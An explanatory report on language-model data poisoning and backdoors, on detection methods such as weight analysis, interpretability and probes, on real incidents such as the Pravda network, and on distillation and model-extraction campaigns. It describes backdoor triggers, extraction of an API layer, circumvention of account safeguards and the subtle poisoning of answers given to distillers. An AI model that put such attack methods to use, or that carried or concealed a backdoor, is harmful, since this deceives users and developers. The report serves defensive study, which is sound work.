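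Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a method that needs no memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns only the normal behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and look for the ones where they differ most.

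They tested eight backdoored models on the same 518 groups of prompts and ranked the groups by this difference. The ten highest-ranked groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74, where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. An attacker who knew about the method and trained a model to evade it could not do so without weakening the backdoor.

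The method suggests a subject to investigate but doesn't establish whether the model was poisoned, because even a clean model will have ten groups at the top of its list. The researchers also made sure that the prompts included a few subjects close to the triggers, since they assumed any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger about a famous novel, but perhaps not for a string of symbols.

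A third approach examines the suspect model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of two small models and recovered part of the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker trained eight models to resist the method, the rules for choosing the best candidate failed. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but an investigator would not know which part to trust.

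Khilar's and Haselhorst's tests both used backdoors added after pretraining, so they don't show whether the methods would find a backdoor that came from web text and had been through months of further training. All three methods also require access to the model's weights, so the model's developer can use them, but customers with only API access cannot.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to identify features, the parts of a model's internal activity that correspond to particular concepts or behaviours. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had a backdoor: a trigger made them switch from English to French or German. It found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor. Suppressing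 a different set of features did stop the language switch.

The researchers could compare prompts with and without the trigger because they already knew what it was. An auditor usually doesn't, so the method is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for discovering one.

Another option is to monitor the model for bad behaviour while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports on linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, a probe scored a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time, without any information about the trigger. Such a probe could be used to block harmful answers, but it would not remove the backdoor. The tested models also had fairly simple behaviours that had been trained in deliberately.

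Hu and colleagues recommend, but did not test, checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by confining the agent to an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. This defence acts on the command itself, so it applies whatever the trigger was. But in a setup request, the attacker's command may look much like a legitimate one, and people who must approve many commands tend to stop reading them.

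### Removing a backdoor without retraining

A developer who finds a backdoor would prefer to remove it from the existing weights, but ordinary clean training does not do this reliably, as the agent experiment showed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more specialised method that disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist it. This improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models its developers tested.

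*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes cutting out the neurons responsible for the backdoor. It also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. If that were common, a defender might discover a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. But in the agent experiment, replacing the rare string with a neutral identifier produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries, so some backdoors are much more specific to their trigger.

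After any such repair, the developer still has to prove that it worked. A developer who knows the trigger can test it directly. Otherwise, the model may seem to behave well only because nobody has found the input that triggers the bad behaviour.

### What would retraining cost?

Training a new model on clean data is the surest remedy if the developer can identify the poisoned data. Otherwise, the developer could pay for a new training run and end up with the same backdoor.

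Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model in 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. This would cost about $5,200 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The three later stages took roughly another 100 chip-hours.

The cost rises quickly with size, because computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters would have 100 times as many as theirs. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 8 trillion tokens, or 80 times as many. It would therefore need about 8,000 times the computation, or 13.8 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, training would cost about $41 million and take 36 days on 16,000 chips.

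This estimate is for an invented model and assumes that the larger run uses its chips just as efficiently. It leaves out salaries, failed runs, testing and post-training. A large developer could pay $41 million, but it might lose more from withdrawing its product for several weeks or from delaying the next model while the chips are busy.

Retraining would take much less computation if the poison entered late. A developer who traced it to the fine-tuning data could go back to a saved copy of the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, which took about 6% of the total computation in the agent experiment. The developer couldn't rely on this if the poison were scattered through a web crawl, because even the early saved copies may have learned from some of it.

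## Has anyone poisoned a working system?

Spammers have tried to poison working filters, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model through its training data. Many incidents that people call data poisoning involve something else, such as sabotaged code or a false web page that a chatbot looked up.

### Tay and Gmail's spam filter

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user asked it to, which involves no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not publish the technical details, so it is unclear how far users changed the model itself. The damage was mainly to Microsoft's reputation, and it was brief because everyone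 could see the posts.

The attacks on Gmail fit the definition of data poisoning better. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter over a few months. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from the reports. The attempts stood out because of their volume. Bursztein did not say how much extra spam got through, so the harm is unknown. Spammers who spread their reports over a year might have been harder to notice.

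### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code. The company denied rumours that the sabotage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were not affected.

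If the accusation is true, this was insider sabotage but not data poisoning, because he changed the training code, not the data. His colleagues reportedly investigated after their experiments kept failing for no clear reason. The loss was computing time and work, and there is no public evidence that a finished model learned any behaviour he had chosen. The case shows that someone in a junior position can disrupt training at a large developer.

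### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people poison data openly, as a form of protest. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that makes small changes to a picture before an artist puts it online. People see little difference, but a model that trains on the picture learns a wrong association, such as linking the word "dog" to the look of a cat. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could make the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a chosen subject incorrectly. People downloaded the program about 250,000 times in its first five days.

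No developer has publicly blamed Nightshade for damage to a released model. Perhaps too few altered pictures reached any one training set, or developers removed them. In 2025, other researchers presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with a reported accuracy of 99.98% and could largely undo them. Nightshade's makers mainly wanted to make it more expensive to train on pictures without permission, so Nightshade may have had some effect without damaging any model.

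Poison Fountain, which The Register reported in January 2026, applies a similar idea to language models. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to code with subtle errors. They told The Register that some of them worked for AI companies and that the 250-document experiment had inspired them. That experiment is weak evidence that their method will work, because it used a rare trigger, whereas their faulty code has to compete with all the correct code in a training set. Advertising the project also helps developers find and block its pages. There is no public evidence that a model has learned from it.

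### The Pravda network

The most widely cited state-linked attempt to poison AI is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that French investigators traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

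The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone read them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The group concluded that the network was probably writing for crawlers instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

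NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked each chatbot one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it included a warning to be cautious.

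Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. About 151 answers repeated a claim, so at least 95 of them had no such link. Two of the chatbots never gave sources, which accounts for some of the gap. In other cases, the chatbot may have found the claim elsewhere or accepted what the question assumed. The 33% figure measures how often chatbots repeated these claims under pressure, and it overstates how many of the repeated claims can be traced to the network.

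NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. A day after the report came out, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said the articles had got into the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard's report made this confusion likely, because it also explained grooming as a way of saturating training data. But the report's examples point to retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so the chatbot had almost certainly looked the article up.

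### The reply about data voids

A data void is a subject with few reliable sources, so a search on it returns whatever else is available. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, argued that such gaps explained the chatbots' answers better than grooming did. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

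Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, referred to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the links to support the claim. All 34 were responses to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's own or new ones based on obscure Pravda stories. No answer to the three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims referred to a Pravda site.

The results differ from NewsGuard's partly because the tests were different. Alyukov and colleagues used fewer chatbots, and only five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for mixing claims that the chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. Their own sample of 416 answers is less informative than its size may suggest, because it contains only 13 questions, each asked 32 times.

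A data void is also consistent with a deliberate campaign. Someone can invent a battle or a scandal that no reliable source covers, then publish the only pages about it. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network is unlikely to be doing this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a reasonable argument about how the network chooses its articles, but it doesn't rule out that the owners want chatbots to find them.

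A newer test shows how much the choice of questions matters. The Global Disinformation Index commissioned questions for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not. On contested or false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

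One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Asked eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. These failures are worrying, but GDI picked the questions because reliable sources were missing, so the 70% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

The results look better with broader questions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the Pravda network in two of 30 queries. In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots did surprisingly well, though some AI summaries in search engines deserved more caution.

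### How to tell retrieval from training

Carl Miller, who co-wrote a 2026 report on Russian influence over chatbots for the British think tank Demos, notes in *AI Manipulation* that planting pages for a chatbot to retrieve works on the live web and leaves the model untouched. Planting such pages is therefore not data poisoning under the definition used here.

Several tests can help distinguish the two:

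| Test | If the chatbot retrieved the claim | If the model learned it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off web search and ask again | The claim should disappear | The claim should remain |
| Ask about a claim newer than the training data | The chatbot can still repeat it | The model cannot have learned it |
| Without search, give half of a distinctive sentence | The model should rarely complete it | The model may complete it word for word |
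| Train a copy without the suspect text | Answers should stay the same | The claim should become less common |

The easiest test is to switch off search, but neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues reported doing so. The test needs a control, because a model may agree with a false statement that was not in its training data if the question is worded as if the statement were true. False claims that nobody has published could serve as the control. If the model accepts them as often as the published ones, its answers are not evidence of poisoning.

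Counting links isn't enough either, because an answer without links may still come from a retrieved page. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. When the researchers blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the claim about as often as before (10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, and the same claims may have been available on unblocked sites.

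There is some evidence that Pravda material has reached training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found text in Common Crawl from the network, from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. The researchers also got a major open-weight model to reproduce some of the state-linked text almost word for word, which suggests that the model had trained on it. The Pravda sites copy from other outlets, so the text may have come from those outlets instead. The result also does not establish that the model would state the claims as true when asked an ordinary question.

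A page in Common Crawl also may not reach a finished training set. The developers of *TildeOpen*, a model for European languages, removed the network's sites from their data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, where its claims could remain even if developers block the original sites.

News reports have also applied the 250-document finding to this case. Centrum.cz presents 250 documents as the number needed to get information into a model. But claims about the war in Ukraine face the same competition as Poison Fountain's code, except where a data void exists.

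### State media and unintended poisoning

The best evidence that government-controlled text has changed language models comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open training dataset with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

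To check commercial models, whose training data is secret, the researchers chose 20-word phrases typical of this state-coordinated text and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test with newer models and found much higher rates. Newer models may memorise more of everything, so the higher rates don't prove that their data contains more propaganda.

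The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in a normal training run, because the original model had seen little Chinese and the new articles came after most of its training.

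Waight and colleagues call the process similar to data poisoning, except that it doesn't require intent. The Chinese government writes these articles to influence people, and developers collect them because they are free and plentiful. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text. The researchers admit that each of their findings could have another explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together.

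*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured state media in the FineWeb dataset. Within English-language state media, the share of pages from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the total. The late rise came mostly from independent publishers blocking crawlers. It also depends on how outlets are classified, since Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America as controlled. In Uyghur, state media made up 17.8% of pages, which leaves much less other text to balance it.

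### A survey in which 26% reported poisoning

If a 2025 survey is right, poisoning is common. IO, which sells compliance software, commissioned the survey of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States, and 26% said their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the previous year.

The figure is weak evidence because the survey did not define "data poisoning" and relied on what managers reported. They might have counted a corrupted customer database, a chatbot that read a malicious web page, or badly labelled data from a supplier. Nobody checked whether an attacker had changed training data or whether a model had learned from it. Many of these organisations may not train models at all. IO also benefits when companies worry about security, though that alone does not make the answers false.

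Poisoning is hard to detect, which is another reason to doubt the number. If a quarter of organisations had noticed real poisoning in one year, even more must have suffered it, and one would expect at least a few dozen detailed public accounts. The 2022 survey of practitioners, in which people were asked to describe what had happened, found two possible cases among 139 participants.

### Are attacks rare or unnoticed?

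The short record could mean that few people poison training data, or that they do it without getting caught. The known incidents do not show which is true, because almost all were easy to notice. Tay posted in public, the spammers sent reports in bulk, and the makers of Nightshade and Poison Fountain announced what they were doing. A hidden backdoor would produce none of these signs.

The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against hidden backdoors if backdoors are likely to be discovered. Suppose attackers had planted five in commercial models. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would stay hidden is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the lack of public cases would be strong evidence against five backdoors. If each had only a 5% chance, the chance that all five would stay hidden is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the lack of public cases would be almost no evidence. Nobody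 knows which of these discovery rates is closer to the real one.

One reason to think attacks are rare is that attackers have an easier option, which is to manipulate what chatbots retrieve. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, sellers on Chinese shopping sites charge about $520 to $4,765 for three months' use of tools that push a client's material into chatbots' answers. A buyer can check the results straight away, while someone who poisons pretraining data may wait a year or more for a model whose developer might have filtered the data out. Court records or leaked files showing that influence groups considered poisoning but chose to manipulate retrieval instead would support this explanation.

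Any attacker who thought poisoning was impractical until the 250-document experiment has had only a year to try it, and some of the models trained on their text may not have been released yet.

Developers could learn more by measuring how often they miss a backdoor. One team could plant harmless backdoors in some models, and another could search for them without knowing which models had them or what triggered them. If the searchers found most of the planted backdoors but none in released models, attacks would probably be rare. If they missed most of the planted ones, finding none in released models would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Finding one malicious backdoor in a model that had been in use for years would be strong evidence that others had escaped notice.

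## What does model theft take, and what does it cost the victim?

A stolen model keeps working for its owner, so theft can go unnoticed, just as a well-hidden backdoor can. The public record of illicit distillation is still much fuller than that of poisoning, though most of it comes from companies that say they are the victims.

### How an API revealed one layer

The best-known extraction attack on commercial language models recovered a single layer, and providers have since made it harder. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a model's calculation, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to write that token next. The step is one multiplication:

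scores = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt and g(p) is the hidden vector, a list of h numbers that the model computes from the prompt. W is a fixed matrix with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, for example, h is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

The scores therefore cannot all vary independently. Suppose h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens. Every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, so an attacker with two lists that were not multiples of each other could build any third list from them. The rank of a collection of lists is the smallest number of them from which all the others can be built. In this example, the rank would never exceed 2, however many prompts the attacker sent. In a real model it stops rising at h, so the attacker learns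 the size of the hidden vector.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose dimensions they could look up. For five of them, the result was within one of the published figure. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation also recovers W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

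Commercial APIs did not show customers every score, but some revealed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these features to reconstruct the full list of scores. They recovered the whole matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, for less than $200, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the work on its models beforehand, and the researchers deleted what they had taken.

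One layer is a small part of a large model. In the Llama model above, W would hold about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the parameters. Earlier researchers had copied entire small networks, but their methods depend on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impractical with words. Those methods also cannot handle several components of modern language models. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack revealed the width of the companies' models, which hints at total size, but no customer could have used the stolen layer in place of the service.

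### What a distiller takes instead

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers to train another model. The stronger model can generate new training examples, write out its reasoning for the other model to imitate, clean existing data, or grade the other model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

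Written-out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is especially valuable because it contains the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Many US developers hide it or show customers only a summary, so distillers put much of their effort into getting a model to reveal it.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out that distillation originally meant only training a model to match another's full set of probabilities, which APIs do not provide. He also explains that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because buying answers through an API is, in effect, a way to rent more computing power without committing to a large cluster.

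### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies went through services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

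Its second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
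| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

The September figures total about 190 million, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that an earlier accusation against Alibaba covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Those dates overlap with the period behind the September figures, so the 28.8 million can't simply be added to the September total.

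Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as the work of its Kimi model. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

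Customers were victims too, because their forwarded requests included passwords for a Russian government database, a Chinese technology company's plans for an AI programme and surveillance records about one person in Chengdu. Anthropic says the customers probably didn't know that a US company would receive their requests.

Other US developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, and Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. These companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind the accusations. But the companies describe the same methods, and Anthropic says that industry partners saw some of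 the same actors on their own platforms.

### The advisory and its impossible dates

Three US agencies endorsed the accusations in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that saying the government knew about the distillation is a weaker claim than saying it directed it.

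Part of the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had certainly come out before R1. OpenAI did not use two of the other names listed, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano".

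DeepSeek published updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That could explain some of the entries, but not how a campaign that ended in mid-2025 used a model from September. The advisory, marked version 1.0, does not address the problem, and the agencies don't appear to have published a corrected version. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use. These mistakes make the lists poor evidence about how any particular model was trained, but they don't clear DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic accuse on the basis of their own records.

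The Chinese government rejects the accusations. A White House memo made a similar charge in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

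Critics also accuse the US companies of a double standard. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Distillation against an owner's terms also happens outside China. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. This may make courts and the public less sympathetic to the victims, but it doesn't reduce their losses.

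### How much does distillation contribute?

Independent writers disagree about how much the copied answers helped. Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That would be enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion tokens. Still, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training.

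One of his reasons is that more data does not reliably make a better model. Researchers have often found that training a student on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly made it worse. Another reason is that reinforcement learning, which now matters more, requires the student to produce its own attempts, which takes up most of the computation. A distiller can have another model grade those attempts but still needs chips to generate them.

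CNAS gives distillation more weight. It argues mainly that skilled, well-funded companies would not keep paying for distillation if it didn't work. It also cites remarks by Chinese engineers, and measurements by the research institute Epoch AI that showed gains on particular benchmarks. The main argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the benefit exceeds the price, which may be low.

CNAS also overstates one comparison. It says that the tokens Anthropic reported in February, even divided among three companies, exceed the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated R1's data at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's range is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. But the companies took unequal shares, and on the same assumptions DeepSeek collected only 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1 was fine-tuned on.

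Lambert's judgement may be out of date, because he wrote before the September figures. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as he assumed the others were, they totalled 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is comparable to all of Dolma, although Alibaba would have used only part of it for training.

A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and only the accused companies have the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but that might reflect either distillation or a decision to concentrate on useful skills.

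### Can a provider stop it?

Distillers adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The resellers have adapted too, and CNAS found that one Chinese reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. When a distiller spreads requests across developers, cloud companies and routing services, no single company sees the whole campaign, and privacy promises limit what a cloud company can tell a developer about its customers.

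Lambert therefore thought distillation seemed almost impossible to restrict fully. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese labs.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the false positive rate was below 0.1%, but the reported remarks don't make clear whether that is a share of alarms or of all checks.

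These are Anthropic's own measurements, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. They cover only what Anthropic can detect, so a distiller who found an unnoticed route would make the figures look better. Someone who gave up on Claude might also turn to another company's model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu abandoned an attempt to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, then moved to an older Claude model and a rival's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

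A large percentage cut may also leave distillers with a lot of data. The claim is about reasoning tokens, but if Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as all three companies collected in total according to the February report. Distillers can still train on Claude's ordinary answers, which customers must be able to read.

### Poisoning the copier

The advisory recommends that providers give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A provider can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, reach correct answers by different routes, or pass the request to a weaker model without saying so. Once the provider has confirmed that someone is distilling maliciously, it can alter the answers in other ways without notice. The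 agencies also say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, presumably so that the changes don't spoil their tests.

A provider whose model is being distilled can weaken its answers, which only makes the data less useful, or alter them so that the resulting model misbehaves, which is data poisoning. The provider has a great advantage over a stranger who posts poisoned comments on the web, because the distiller collects the provider's text deliberately and may build much of a fine-tuning dataset from it. General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned, which could be large in this case.

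The distiller can respond by checking the answers. The agencies say the Chinese companies already use quality tests designed to detect such countermeasures. A wrong sum is easy to discard if a program can verify it. Subtle flaws in a long argument are harder to find, but an honest customer would have just as much trouble with them.

The main danger of the method is that a provider may wrongly suspect a customer. The Next Web points out that every such customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The method could also harm people who never dealt with the provider. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Claude's answers to their own customers, so altering those answers would have misled ordinary users of Kimi and DeepSeek.

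*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani and colleagues, shows one way to limit the damage to honest users. A language model normally picks each token according to its probability. The method adjusts the choice:

adjusted score = (log-probability ÷ τ) + λ × Δ

Here τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a small stand-in student's performance. A larger λ gives this harm more weight. In tests on mathematics problems, students learned less from the adjusted text than from ordinary text of similar accuracy, but raising λ far enough also makes the teacher's answers worse. The tests used small open models, and a real distiller could mix in other data or repair the text before training on it.

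Some traits can pass through distillation without appearing in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a model instructed to love owls wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered the sequences and trained a copy of the original model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. In another test, the teacher model had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code. Students trained on its filtered numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

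The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. With different base models, the traits usually did not pass to the student. The researchers proved a limited version of this mathematically: if both start with the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A provider therefore probably can't use this effect against a rival that trains its own base model, as the large Chinese companies do. The effect matters more when a developer distills its own models. If a poisoned model writes training data for a successor built from the same base model, filtering the text may not keep the planted trait out of the successor.

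### Stealing the file

Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or an insider. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct methods of attack, including stealing an employee's login, exploiting unknown software flaws, bribing or threatening staff, tampering with hardware before delivery and entering a building.

The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand.

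| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | $10 million |
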